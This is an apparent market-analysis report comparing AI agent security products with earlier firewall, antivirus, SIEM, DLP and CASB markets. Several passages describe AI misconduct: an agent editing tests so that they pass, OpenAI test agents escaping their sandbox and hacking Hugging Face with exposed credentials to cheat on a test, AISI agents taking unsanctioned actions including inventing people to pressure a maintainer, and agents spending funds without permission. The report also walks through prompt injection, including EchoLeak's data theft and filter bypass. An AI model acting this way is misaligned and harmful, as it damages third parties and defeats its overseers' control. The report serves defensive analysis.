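# What Earlier Security Product Booms Predict About the Market for AI Safety Tools

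## What the five earlier products do, and what is sold to protect AI agents

AI agent security companies sell products that find, limit, monitor or test AI agents and the models behind them. An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and acts through tools such as email, browsers, databases and code. Specialist companies began selling protection for language models around 2023 and turned to agents as their use spread. AI agent security is now the largest commercial part of AI safety tooling, which also includes tools for testing or monitoring a model's own behaviour.

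This report compares AI agent security with five earlier computer security markets: firewalls, antivirus, security information and event management (SIEM), data loss prevention (DLP) and cloud access security brokers (CASB). Vendors sold each product as the answer to a new danger, and larger companies bought many of those vendors. Whether the market for AI agent security will develop the same way depends partly on what the products do, because several of the new ones reuse an old mechanism and probably inherit its weaknesses.

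### Firewalls and antivirus

A firewall decides which network traffic may pass between two networks. Ingham and Forrest, in *Network Firewalls*, set three conditions: the firewall stands at the boundary between the networks, all traffic between them passes through it, and it can let some of that traffic through while blocking the rest. The second condition matters most because an organisation with a thousand badly maintained computers may never fix them all, but it can force all their outside traffic through one choke point and protect that. The firewall does nothing about traffic that takes another route. Radack (2009), in *Protecting Information Systems with Firewalls*, a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), noted that attacks from one internal machine on another often did not pass through early firewalls.

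The oldest kind of firewall is the packet filter. Networks carry data in small packets, each with a header that gives its source, its destination and a port number indicating the type of service. A packet filter compares the header with a list of rules and forwards or drops the packet. It ignores the contents and, in its original form, keeps no record of earlier packets. Attackers exploited this by falsely marking packets as part of an existing connection, and the filter let them in. Stateful inspection fixed the problem by keeping a table of open connections. When a machine inside the network opens a connection, the firewall records it in the table, admits the replies and removes the entry when the connection ends. It blocks any supposed reply that matches no entry.

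A proxy is stricter than a packet filter. The outside machine connects to the proxy, which opens a second connection to the inside machine, so no packet travels directly between the two. The proxy also interprets the service it relays, so it can enforce finer rules. *A Toolkit and Methods for Internet Firewalls* (Ranum and Avolio, 1994) gives the example of a file-transfer proxy that lets staff fetch files from outside but not send any out. Ranum and Avolio's mail proxy had about 700 lines of code, compared with 20,000 in sendmail, the mail program it shielded. It carried out only the five commands needed to hand over a message and returned an error for all others. They acknowledged that a correctly delivered message could still carry something that triggered a fault in a mail program further inside, and they expected an arms race over such messages in which the defender would always be reacting.

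Antivirus software checks what has arrived on a computer, by any route, and removes malicious programs. Its original method is to search for signatures, which are sequences of bytes that occur in a virus and, analysts hope, in no legitimate program. The vendor's analysts take a signature from a copy of the virus and send it to every customer. The scanner then searches files for known signatures and repairs, isolates or deletes the files that match. The German company G DATA says in *What actually is a virus scanner?* that its 1987 scanner was "probably" the first, though there are other contenders.

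Signatures detect only malware that someone has already identified, so vendors soon added heuristics, rules of thumb about what malicious code looks like. A heuristic scanner may search a program for suspicious instructions, or run it inside a simulated computer and check whether it copies itself or overwrites files. Behaviour monitoring checks for similar actions by programs running on the real machine.

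No combination of these can be complete. Fred Cohen, the American computer scientist who defined the computer virus, proved in 1987 that no program can separate every virus from every harmless program. For any detector, someone can write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the verdict is "harmless" and does nothing if the verdict is "virus", so the detector is wrong either way. The everyday problem is customised malware. NIST's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, from 2013, rates antivirus as highly effective against known malware but much less effective against customised malware, which attackers could by then produce from ready-made toolkits, including a new variant for each victim if they wanted.

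### SIEM, DLP and CASB

A SIEM collects logs from many sources and raises its own, supposedly better, alerts. Firewalls, antivirus software and intrusion-detection systems already write logs and raise alarms. By the late 1990s, intrusion-detection systems in particular, which watch networks for signs of attack, were producing more alerts than people could handle. Anton Chuvakin, who joined a SIEM vendor in 2002, recalled in Security Boulevard's *20 Years of SIEM* (2022) that this overload led to the creation of SIEMs.

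It works in four steps. First, it collects the logs, either over the network or through a small program on each machine. (This program is also called an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.) Second, it normalises the logs, which means putting the same facts into the same form. NIST's 2006 *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* gives the example of one system that records "2:34:56 P.M. EDT" in a field called Timestamp, while another records "14:34" in a field called Event Time and keeps the time zone elsewhere. A person can see that the two may refer to the same moment, but software can match them only after someone has written down what each field of each product means. Third, it correlates the logs, using rules to link entries from one or more sources. One failed login means little, but three failures in a minute from one machine, followed by a success and a large file copy, may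 mean that someone has guessed a password. Fourth, it alerts a human analyst.

The early steps, such as collecting logs, have stayed difficult. Chuvakin remembered engineers struggling in 2002 to get logs out of a well-known firewall, and in 2022 he saw engineers struggling to do the same with cloud services. Vendors first sold security information management, mostly for auditing, and security event management, mostly for responding to incidents. According to SC Media, the two terms were combined in 2005 by Gartner, a research firm whose market categories many buyers follow. Eight years later, SC Media found that the category's boundaries were unclear again.

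DLP software recognises sensitive data and stops it from leaving the organisation or reports when it does. *Understanding and Selecting a DLP Solution*, by the analyst Rich Mogull (2007), compares content to a letter and context to the envelope around it. A packet filter examines the envelope, whereas DLP has to read the letter, which it does in three main ways. The first is to look for a pattern that describes the shape of the data, such as sixteen digits that satisfy the checksum built into card numbers, although one random number in ten also passes that check. The second is to compute short codes, called a fingerprint, from passages of a protected document or rows of a customer database, and look for the same codes in outgoing data. This catches pasted paragraphs but not paraphrases. The third is to use a classifier, a statistical model trained on examples of, say, contracts, to estimate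 whether a new document is one too. A classifier can recognise a contract that nobody has registered, but it sometimes mistakes other documents for contracts.

Vendors apply these methods in three places. According to the architecture part of the same series from Securosis, Mogull's firm, storage scanning covers data at rest, network monitoring covers data in motion, and software on the user's machine covers data in use, which the user might copy to a USB stick. Websense, a DLP vendor, sponsored the collected edition of the series, although Mogull wrote it independently.

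Securosis' *DLP Is A Feature* (2007) traces data loss prevention (DLP) to a feature added around 2001 or 2002 to Vericept, a product companies used to catch staff looking at pornography or gambling at work. In 2006, EDUCAUSE Review's *Do You Know Where Your Data Are?* still used the terms "data leakage" and "outbound content monitoring and filtering". By January 2007 the vendor Vontu was selling "Data Loss Prevention" under that name, as its announcement in Network Computing's *Vontu Rolls Out DLP Tool update from January 2007* (2007) shows. Once the label sold, people applied it more broadly. TaoSecurity's *Data Leakage Protection Thoughts* (2009) quotes an InformationWeek reviewer as saying that backup software, disk encryption or a virus scanner could loosely count as DLP.

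CASB came last, after companies had moved files and customer records into cloud services such as Salesforce, Box and Office 365. Employees at home could reach all of this data without going through the office network or its firewall. A CASB puts a control point between an organisation's staff and the cloud services they use. Most products started with discovery, which meant reading the organisation's firewall logs and listing the cloud services that staff were already using. There were usually far more of these than the IT department had approved.

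The broker can control the use of cloud services in two modes. In proxy mode, traffic between the employee and the cloud service passes through the broker, which can block an upload as it happens. It can inspect only the traffic routed through it, and it can break when the cloud service changes its web pages. In API mode, the broker connects to the cloud service's administrative interface (an API is a set of commands that one program offers to another) and inspects files and sharing settings there. If a salesperson makes a customer list public, the broker finds the open link some minutes later and closes it, whichever device the salesperson used. But it acts only after the fact, and it can inspect and change only what the cloud provider's interface allows. The provider is the platform owner, meaning the maker of the system under protection, and it may sell the same protection itself.

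### AI agents and the products sold for them

An agent is a language model with an ordinary program around it. The program gives the model a text containing the user's request and a description of the available tools, and the model responds with more text. If that response is a tool call, such as a mailbox search, the program runs it, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

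AI agents are vulnerable because the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as one run of text. Developers label the parts and train models to put the user's wishes above anything in fetched content, which makes a model less likely to obey a stranger but doesn't rule it out. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, and these make it act against its user's wishes. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in September 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. SQL injection can be reliably prevented because a database can take commands and data through separate channels, but language models have no equally reliable way to separate the two.

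In a harmless example, a user asks an AI assistant what is in tomorrow's calendar. A stranger has sent an invitation whose description tells any AI assistant to rename all of tomorrow's meetings "Cake". The agent reads this instruction when it fetches the calendar and, if the attack works, renames the meetings. Older products would detect little wrong. The firewall registers an encrypted connection to an approved service. The invitation contains no program for antivirus to match, and no card number is leaving for DLP to stop. The SIEM receives a log entry in which an authorised account edits its own calendar. The closest precedent is the correctly delivered message that Ranum and Avolio worried about in 1994, a residual problem for mail proxies that is the main one for agents.

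Vendors sell roughly five kinds of product against this and related attacks, often in one bundle.

Guardrails and gateways are the most familiar products for protecting AI agents. A guardrail is a filter that inspects what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks what it classes as harmful. It is usually a smaller model trained on examples of attacks. A gateway is a service through which an organisation routes traffic between its agents, models and tools, which makes it a natural place to run guardrails. A gateway sits where a proxy firewall would and has the same problem, that traffic can go around it. A guardrail works more like antivirus, since it learns from past attacks and uses their resemblance to new ones to detect them. This combination is weaker than it looks, because the 1994 mail proxy could carry out five commands and refuse everything else, and nobody can write such a list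 for English. Many gateways also do the job of DLP by scanning prompts for customer records or source code that staff paste into chatbots.

Discovery and posture management software identifies which agents an organisation is running, who set them up, what data they can reach and which settings are risky. It closely resembles a CASB. It searches logs for unapproved agents and queries the administrative interfaces of approved ones, so it too depends on what the platform owner chooses to expose.

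Products for agent identity and permissions give each agent its own account, restrict that account to what the task needs and may hold certain actions, such as payments, until a person approves them. Of the five older products, the firewall is the most similar, because a well-configured firewall blocks everything its rules do not expressly permit. But these products descend more directly from the systems that manage employees' logins and access rights, which are not among the five. The great advantage of agent permission controls is that they do not have to recognise an attack to work. An agent that can read a calendar but not edit it cannot rename meetings, even if an invitation contains instructions to do so. However, these controls also limit what an agent can do, and people buy agents largely because they can do a lot.

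Runtime monitoring records an agent's prompts, tool calls and results, and raises an alert or halts the agent when the sequence looks wrong. It gathers and correlates records as a SIEM does, and stops actions as the behaviour monitoring in antivirus does. It is harder than either because an agent's legitimate work may change from one hour to the next, which makes it difficult to define a baseline of normal behaviour.

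Automated testing, which vendors call automated red teaming, runs many attacks against an agent, ideally before anyone relies on it, and lists the ones that succeed. None of the five older products does this. Radack advises organisations to test their firewall rules periodically, which is a similar task, but scanners that search networks for known software flaws are a closer match.

All of these products mainly defend against outside attackers. A separate group of tools checks the model's own behaviour. For example, a developer might ask an agent to repair a program until it passes its tests, and the agent might edit the tests instead. A guardrail trained to detect injected instructions would miss this because nobody injected any. The tools for this problem include evaluations that test for deception or rule-breaking in staged situations, second models that monitor an agent's reasoning and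 actions, and methods for examining a model's internal computations. Their main users so far are the laboratories that build models and the institutes that study them, so the commercial market is much smaller.

The older products are a poor guide to this second group. Firewall vendors never had to consider whether the computers they protected might behave well only during testing. DLP comes closest, since it watches people the organisation trusts. Patrizio (2007), in *Data Loss Prevention Software Goes Interactive*, attributed much of its growth to accidental rather than malicious incidents. The two groups also overlap in runtime monitoring. If an agent deletes a customer database, the record of the deletion looks the same whether a hidden instruction or the model's own misjudgement caused it, so the investigator has to review everything the agent read to find the cause.

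### Six markets side by side

| Market | Triggering event | First commercial product | Category name | Main takeover years | Present form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Morris worm, 1988 | DEC SEAL, 1991 | Late 1980s | 1998–2004 | Multi-function appliance or cloud service; basic version in operating systems |
| Antivirus | Brain virus, 1986 | Several scanners, 1987 | About 1988 | 1994–1998; 2016–2022 | Built into Windows; part of wider suites for companies |
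| SIEM | No single event; alert overload, late 1990s | By 1999 | 2005 | 2006–2011; 2024 | Core of security operations suites |
| DLP | US breach-notification law and disclosures, 2003–2005 | About 2001–2002 | By January 2007 | 2006–2009 | Feature of email, cloud and network suites |
| CASB | No single event; unapproved cloud use, about 2010–2012 | About 2011 | 2012 | 2015–2018 | Part of cloud-delivered network security bundles |
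| AI agent security | Prompt injection named and ChatGPT released, 2022 | Guardrails for language models, 2023 | Unsettled | From 2024 | Point products beside suite modules and platform owners' own controls |

The dates for first products are the least certain, because they depend on what counts as one. For example, the IT History Society gives 2001 as the year Vontu was founded, which may not be the year it first sold a product. Still, the time between the first product and the first wave of takeovers seems to have shrunk, from about seven years for firewalls, antivirus and SIEM to five or less for DLP and CASB, and roughly one for AI agent security.

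The usual account of these markets is a life cycle. As a hypothesis, it has five steps:

1. A frightening event turns a weakness that specialists already knew about into something managers will pay to fix.
2. Vendors crowd in with point products, each doing one security job, and claim more for them than buyers can check.
3. Independent tests, standards, regulations and insurers' demands give buyers a yardstick, and in some cases make the purchase compulsory.
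4. Larger security companies buy the specialists, while platform owners build their own versions.
5. The product survives mostly as a feature of a platform, a suite that bundles many security jobs, and does a narrower job than its first sellers promised, but a useful one.

The products in the table only partly fit this scheme. Only firewalls and antivirus have a clear triggering event. DLP products existed before the disclosures that made them sell, and SIEM grew out of a nuisance that earlier security products had created. The last step may not be final either. In Security Boulevard's *A Logging History Lesson* (2021), Raffael Marty described three newer categories that split off from SIEM. Two had already nearly disappeared as separate markets, because their vendors had merged into SIEM platforms or added SIEM to their own. AI agent security may not follow the scheme's order, because the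 takeovers of step four began in 2024, before buyers had agreed on a name for the category or a test of whether its products worked.

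## How a frightening event becomes a crowded market

Specialists often know about a weakness for years before anyone pays to fix it. A frightening event can change that by making the risk vivid to people who never read security bulletins, and newspapers bring the story to the executives who control budgets. A security manager whose budget request was rejected last year can ask again and cite the coverage, and an executive who refuses a second time now takes a personal risk. The event also gives sellers a name for the problem, so they can advertise a fix instead of explaining a class of technical flaw.

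A frightening event produces a market only if there are buyers. The Morris worm struck in 1988, before most future firewall customers were on the internet, and the first commercial firewall followed more than two years later. By contrast, some shops sold out of antivirus software before the Michelangelo virus was due to activate in March 1992, though it did little damage.

### The Morris worm and the first firewalls

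On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer without anyone's help. It clogged several thousand machines, including some at Berkeley, Stanford and NASA. Avolio writes in *Firewalls and Internet Security, the Second Hundred (Internet) Years* that this was when the people who had built the internet realised it was no longer a closed community of trusted colleagues. No company sold firewalls yet, and they responded by sharing advice and starting security mailing lists.

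Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) delivered the first commercial firewall to a large chemical company on 13 June 1991. By then businesses were joining the internet, and Ranum and Avolio later attributed the demand for firewalls to this. Sellers could cite the worm to persuade these newcomers, and later attacks gave them more recent examples. Avolio lists a mass theft of passwords in the winter of 1994 and a series of attacks in January 1996 that knocked sites offline.

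DEC's timeline and Dark Reading's *Who Invented the Firewall?* both date the first commercial firewall to 1992. The difference between that date and 1991 probably comes from what counts as a product. DEC built the 1991 system for one customer. Over the following months, Marcus Ranum rewrote much of the code and the company named it SEAL.

Rivals appeared quickly. Raptor's Eagle came out about six months after DEC's first delivery, and the ANS InterLock followed. In October 1993 Trusted Information Systems (TIS) released its firewall toolkit for free, with source code, and later built a commercial product, Gauntlet, on it. In 1994 Check Point introduced Firewall-1, which administrators could set up with icons and a mouse instead of editing text files. By 1996, about eight years after the worm, there was a trade show, FireWallCon '96, which Cobb's Blog's *Firewalls 1996 to 2008* (2008) describes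 as probably the first full-scale commercial conference on firewalls and internet security.

### Michelangelo

The Michelangelo virus spread on floppy disks. If someone left an infected disk in the drive and switched the computer on, the virus copied itself to the hard disk, and from there to any writable floppy the user inserted. It did nothing else until 6 March, when it overwrote parts of the hard disk. Graham Cluley's *Memories of the Michelangelo virus*, the recollections of a programmer who worked for a British antivirus company at the time, credits Roger Riordan, an Australian, with discovering the virus in February 1991. Nothing in the virus referred to Michelangelo. Riordan chose the name because a friend shared the artist's birthday.

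*Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992) begins its timeline of the Michelangelo virus scare on 28 January 1992, when newswires reported that the computer maker Leading Edge had shipped up to 500 infected machines. The same day, another company, Osicom Technologies, announced that it would bundle an antivirus package. The story grew over the next five weeks. American Journalism Review's *The Little Virus That Didn't* attributes the story's appeal to a recognisable name, a fixed date and a very large number.

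The number came from John McAfee, who ran the antivirus company McAfee Associates. The press quoted him as saying that as many as five million computers might be infected. *Software Hard Sell* (Quittner, 1992) pointed out a month later that some reports failed to mention that he sold the remedy. McAfee replied that journalists had misquoted him and that they had called him, not the other way round. Warnings also came from outside the industry. CERT/CC (1992), the response centre that the US government had funded after the Morris worm, advised all sites to test for the virus before 6 March.

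People rushed to buy antivirus software. According to Quittner, the retailer Egghead said its antivirus sales had risen 3,000 percent, an executive at Norton reported a fivefold increase that had left the company short of stock, and users of the online service CompuServe downloaded antivirus programs 49,000 times in a week. Johanns's figures for Parsons Technology are perhaps the most informative, because they include a baseline. The company had sold 50,000 antivirus programs in two years, and 16 percent of those sales came in February 1992. That is 8,000 copies, or nearly four times the monthly average. The University of Hamburg offered a free removal tool and, according to Cluley, received 28 mailbags of requests.

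The virus did very little damage on 6 March. USA Today's *Decisionline* (1992) cited an expert who knew of only about 2,000 reports of damage worldwide by late that day, and the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on March 6th* puts the spread at a few thousand machines. Cluley's employer received a few dozen reports, some of which may have described ordinary faults that owners blamed on the virus.

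The low toll alone doesn't prove the warnings wrong. Five million was the number of machines that might carry the virus, while 2,000 was the number of damage reports after many owners had searched their disks and removed it. Antivirus vendors later argued that the publicity had prevented a disaster. Judging that claim requires knowing how common the virus was beforehand, which IBM had been tracking.

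*Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) draws on six years of incident records from several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies. The records showed that the Michelangelo virus was not very prevalent before the scare. White and his colleagues estimated that random hardware faults would destroy about as many hard disks on 6 March as the virus would. In the two weeks before that date, reports of viruses of all kinds rose to unprecedented levels because people were looking for them. They found Stoned, a virus that mostly just displayed a message, about three times as often as Michelangelo.

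The scare did some good, largely by accident, because it led people to remove many viruses that nobody had warned about. Incident reports fell below their earlier level for a few months, then rose again. White and colleagues thought that companies like those in their sample would have caught most of the same infections within weeks anyway. This applies less to home users, many of whom had no antivirus software. Over the longer run, changes in computers affected the spread of viruses far more than antivirus sales did. Viruses that infected program files nearly disappeared after 1992 because they tended to stop Windows from starting, so users had to remove them. Antivirus software did reduce the size of outbreaks within well-run organisations. IBM's researchers said that it had little effect on the world as a whole, and their claim is more credible because IBM sold antivirus software.

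The sellers kept more of the benefit. McAfee Associates went public in October 1992 and raised $42 million. It was already an established business before the Michelangelo virus scare, with 10,000 paying licensees by 1992, including 66 of the hundred largest American companies, but *Network Associates Inc*, a company history, names the scare as a big factor in that year's growth. The industry as a whole lost credibility, since newspapers that had printed the warnings then accused antivirus companies of exploiting fear. Even so, many customers stayed. When 6 March next fell on a working day, in 1995, The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer Virus Update* found that businesses had become aware of the threat and that most of the anxiety had gone.

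### Lost data and unapproved cloud services

The frightening events behind the DLP market became public because of a law. Before July 2003, an American company that lost customers' personal data could usually keep quiet about it. A California law that took effect that month required companies to tell residents when an unauthorised person had acquired certain unencrypted data about them, such as a name together with a social security number. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint had to send such notices, and many other states soon passed similar laws. Reporters used the notices to write a steady stream of stories, each naming a company and giving a number of victims. In January 2007 the retailer TJX disclosed an intrusion that it later said had exposed at least 45.7 million payment cards.

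These disclosures helped sell DLP even though it was poorly suited to preventing the breaches they described. ChoicePoint's fraudsters had posed as legitimate businesses and bought the records. TJX's intruders reportedly entered through a store's poorly protected wireless network. DLP works best when an employee carelessly emails a spreadsheet, a common way to lose data that rarely makes national news. Security managers could still cite the TJX breach prominently in their budget requests.

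Vendors of cloud access security brokers (CASBs) sold their products without a frightening public event. They ran their discovery tools for prospective customers, who were alarmed by the lists of unapproved cloud services the tools found. Vendors of AI discovery software can sell the same way, with lists of unapproved agents.

### Why so many sellers arrive

The first version of a security product costs little to build. In the history of the TIS toolkit that Ranum and Avolio posted online, Ranum recalls writing his first file-transfer proxy over a Christmas break, so that colleagues could fetch files without having accounts on DEC's gateway machine. A salesman then sold a copy of the whole setup to a very large customer before Ranum had written a manual or looked for a name. Once the toolkit was free, more than 50,000 people downloaded it, and any of them could study a working firewall before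 building one. DEC took six months to turn SEAL into a standalone product, according to a company journal that Hewlett-Packard later republished. A basic guardrail is probably cheaper still, since a small team can start from a freely downloadable model and public collections of attacks. The later work of keeping any of these products effective costs much more.

Venture capital lets companies enter before they have many customers. Summit Partners' *McAfee* page dates the firm's investment to 1991, the year before the scare, and Quittner reported that McAfee had recently received $10 million from venture capitalists who were waiting to sell shares to the public. Investors can profit even if the danger is smaller than the headlines suggest, as long as other people take it seriously until the investors sell.

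Investors are now funding many small deals in AI security. Zeltser, a security specialist who helps maintain a catalogue of products for defending AI, cites Mike Privette's analysis of three years of funding. AI security accounted for 9 percent of cybersecurity deals but only 3 percent of the money, so its average deal was about a third the size of the average cybersecurity deal. Those figures include companies that use AI for security work as well as companies that protect AI.

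Other sellers enter the market by relabelling existing products, much as backup and encryption tools came to be sold as DLP. When Zeltser and his collaborator Sounil Yu searched for products that help an organisation recover after an attack on its AI systems, they mostly found announcements, promised features and general-purpose recovery tools with an AI label. Relabelling isn't always dishonest, because a scanner that finds flaws in a programmer's code can also find them in code written by a model.

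A product category's name often comes from a research firm. Gartner named SIEM in 2005 and CASB in 2012. Once a category has a name, companies can budget for it and call for bids, and vendors can see which features they need to make the shortlist. Richard Stiennon, a former Gartner analyst who now runs the research firm IT-Harvest, argues in KBKast's *Why AI Security Will Define The Future Of Digital Defence* (2026) that a busy security chief cannot also be an expert on the industry and has to rely on analysts. He sells such research, but the point is hard to dispute in a field with more than 4,000 vendors. He also says the large research firms mostly follow large vendors, because their large customers buy from those vendors.

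A good product can lose sales if its best feature has no name. Ranum and Avolio, who wrote that they "just weren't marketing guys", note that their 1993 toolkit already checked the contents of traffic as well as its address labels, a method later sellers called "deep packet inspection".

### Klepper's account of shakeouts

Steven Klepper, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, studied why many new industries fill with companies and then lose most of them while sales are still growing. For example, well over 200 companies made cars in the United States around 1909, but only a handful remained by 1960. According to his best-known explanation, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1996, this can happen without a slump in demand or a single invention that makes the losers obsolete.

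Large companies gain more from research that lowers the cost of each unit, because the saving grows with the number of units sold while the cost of the research stays the same. If $1 million of research cuts the cost of each unit by 50 cents, a company selling five million units a year is $1.5 million ahead after one year, while a company selling 100,000 needs twenty years to break even. Large companies therefore do more of this research, and their costs fall further.

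Klepper also assumes that companies grow gradually and differ in how good they are at inventing new features. Early on, prices are high enough for small newcomers to survive on a clever feature. As the larger companies expand and cut costs, prices fall until entering is no longer profitable, and the smallest and least inventive companies leave. The early entrants tend to last because they have had longer to grow. In later work, Klepper and Kenneth Simons found that experience in a related business also helped. Companies that had made radios before televisions survived longer than other television makers and came to dominate the industry.

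Security software costs almost nothing to copy, so large vendors gain little from cheaper production. The closest equivalent is their advantage in threat research. Sending a new antivirus signature to a million customers costs hardly more than sending it to one, and a company that sees attacks on many customers' agents can train its guardrail on all of them. If that advantage is strong, Klepper's account predicts that the number of AI agent security vendors will rise, peak and fall while spending continues to grow, and that the survivors will mostly be early entrants and established security companies. In that case, a fall in the number of vendors would not be evidence that the danger was imaginary.

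The prediction has no date, and two characteristics of security markets could make it wrong. Attackers keep changing what the product has to do, which can give newcomers with a clever feature another chance to enter. Vendors also often leave by selling themselves to a larger company, sometimes long before costs or prices have forced anyone out.

### The AI incidents

AI agents now have frightening events of their own, though these vary a good deal in how much anyone lost.

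EchoLeak, which became public in June 2025, was a demonstration by the vendor Aim Security that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email. Copilot is an assistant that searches a company's mail and documents. The email carried hidden instructions. When Copilot retrieved the email while answering an employee's question, the instructions made Copilot put private data into a web address, and a Microsoft Teams service that Copilot was allowed to contact passed the request on to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a technical study of the flaw, describes how the email also got past Microsoft's own filter for prompt injection. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. As with Michelangelo,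 the warning came from a company selling protection, but Aim had reported a specific flaw that Microsoft could check.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several released and unreleased models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they used an internal service for downloading software to get online and to exchange messages. While looking for answers to their test, they found 14 Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet. They used these and previously unknown flaws to run code on dozens of the company's servers and take a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19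 July, nine days after the agents had found the credentials.

Many of the agents already had the answer but carried on because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had obtained it.

On 21 July, Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the models had hacked a company to cheat on a test. Advice and sales pitches followed. Forrester, another research firm, told security teams in *An AI Security Facepalm* that they needed records of an agent's prompts, tools, credentials and decisions. IT Brew ran a pitch from the vendor JumpCloud for governing AI agents above its news story, *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*.

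A few days later, agents caused a similar problem at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, and its advice to businesses was mostly ordinary security practice, including caution about code from outsiders.

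More disclosures came in October. OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover and disclose them. Headlines can also make a loss sound larger than it was. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, explains that the agent spent test-network tokens, which had little real value, to pay the fees for trying out an app. It did so without permission, which is a good reason to worry about the agent, but nobody lost much money. Some of the increase in reported incidents may also have occurred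 because more people were looking, which was the cause of the peak in IBM's records before 6 March 1992.

EchoLeak is the only one of these cases in which the danger came from an outsider's hidden instructions, and it had no known victim. Hugging Face was attacked, but no outsider had told the agents to do it, so guardrails against prompt injection would have helped little. Stricter isolation, narrower permissions, closer monitoring and checks on the model's own behaviour would have helped more. Vendors of every kind can still cite the incident, as DLP vendors could cite TJX.

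### How large and how crowded the market is

Gartner (2026) forecasts that organisations will spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026, 83 percent more than in 2025. It expects spending to reach $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028.

| Segment | 2026, $ million | 2027, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 851 |
| AI usage control | 433 | 749 |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 462 |
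| AI gateways | 251 | 429 |
| Other | 1,368 | 2,292 |
| Total | 2,835 | 4,783 |

Gartner lists nearly half the spending under "Other", so it can't yet assign much of the market to the categories it has named. It expects start-ups to crowd into application security and usage control, and larger companies to buy many of them. It expects the big vendors to keep their lead in gateways and governance platforms, because these products extend systems they already sell. Klepper found a similar pattern with the radio makers.

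Zeltser and Yu's AI Defense Matrix Catalog gives a better picture of the crowding. It sorts 239 products into a grid with eight rows for things to protect, such as the model or an agent's identity, and six columns for kinds of security work: governing, identifying, protecting, detecting, responding and recovering. Vendors claim that almost half of the products cover the same cell, which is protecting the data that flows through an AI system in use, such as prompts and retrieved documents. More than a quarter of the 48 cells are empty. Only nine products cover any kind of response to an attack, and two cover recovery.

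Zeltser's explanation is that software can do much of the work of protecting and detecting, while response and recovery depend on people. Prompt filters are also among the easier products to build, which probably attracts more sellers. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had to stop its test runs, lock away a model and work out what dozens of agents had done over several weeks. Very few of the 239 products are designed for any of these tasks, so a buyer preparing for a similar incident has little to choose from.

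Other counts of the market are higher. Stiennon had 354 AI security vendors on his list in the interview KBKast broadcast in April 2026, and said he was adding two a day. His list includes companies that use AI for security work, such as sorting alerts, which Zeltser and Yu leave out. He also adds a company as soon as it has a web page, so some of his vendors may have little to sell yet. He counts companies, while Zeltser and Yu count products, and one company may sell several.

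Two additions a day would come to about 700 a year, but Stiennon says that only about 220 start-ups normally launch in all of cybersecurity each year. Unless launches have more than tripled, many of the additions must be existing companies that he has newly found or that have moved into AI, whether with a new product or a new label. To tell whether Klepper's peak has passed, we would need a consistent yearly count of independent companies with a working product for protecting AI. Neither total is such a count, and more than one in ten of the products in Zeltser and Yu's catalogue already belong to a company that has changed owners.

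## Why buyers cannot judge quality and sellers overclaim

A buyer choosing among 239 products may not be able to tell whether one works even after owning it for a year. A year without a breach can mean that the product stopped every attack, that nobody attacked, or that an intruder got in unnoticed. The product's log doesn't show which of these happened, because it lists only the attacks that the product recognised.

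Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of a serious breach each year, and a product would halve it. The company will probably avoid a serious breach in any given year either way, since its chance of doing so is 95 percent with the product and 90 percent without it. By the usual statistical standards, someone would have to follow roughly 430 similar companies with the product and 430 without it for a year to detect the difference reliably.

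A breach doesn't prove that a security product is bad, because the vendor can blame the customer's settings and may be right. Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) quotes a security expert at a company with less than $10 million in revenue who found its firewalls extremely complex to set up and still wasn't sure the settings were correct. With AI agents, the vendor can also blame the model, the customer's instructions to it or the permissions it was granted.

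### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how poor products can drive out good ones when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His main example was used cars, so a market like this is called a "market for lemons", after the American slang for a bad car.

Suppose a good security product is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 70 to make, while a poor one is worth 20 and costs 10. Half the products are good, but buyers cannot tell which. A product picked at random is worth 60 on average, so buyers offer 60. At that price the makers of good products would lose 10 on every sale, so they leave. Buyers notice that only poor products remain and cut their offer to 20, which still earns the makers of poor products 10 per sale. The market loses the 30 of value that each sale of a good product would have created.

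The market collapses only if too few of the products are good. If more than five in eight were good, the average would rise above the 70 that careful makers need to charge, and those makers could stay. Hurried newcomers can therefore harm careful makers as well as their own customers, by pulling the average below 70.

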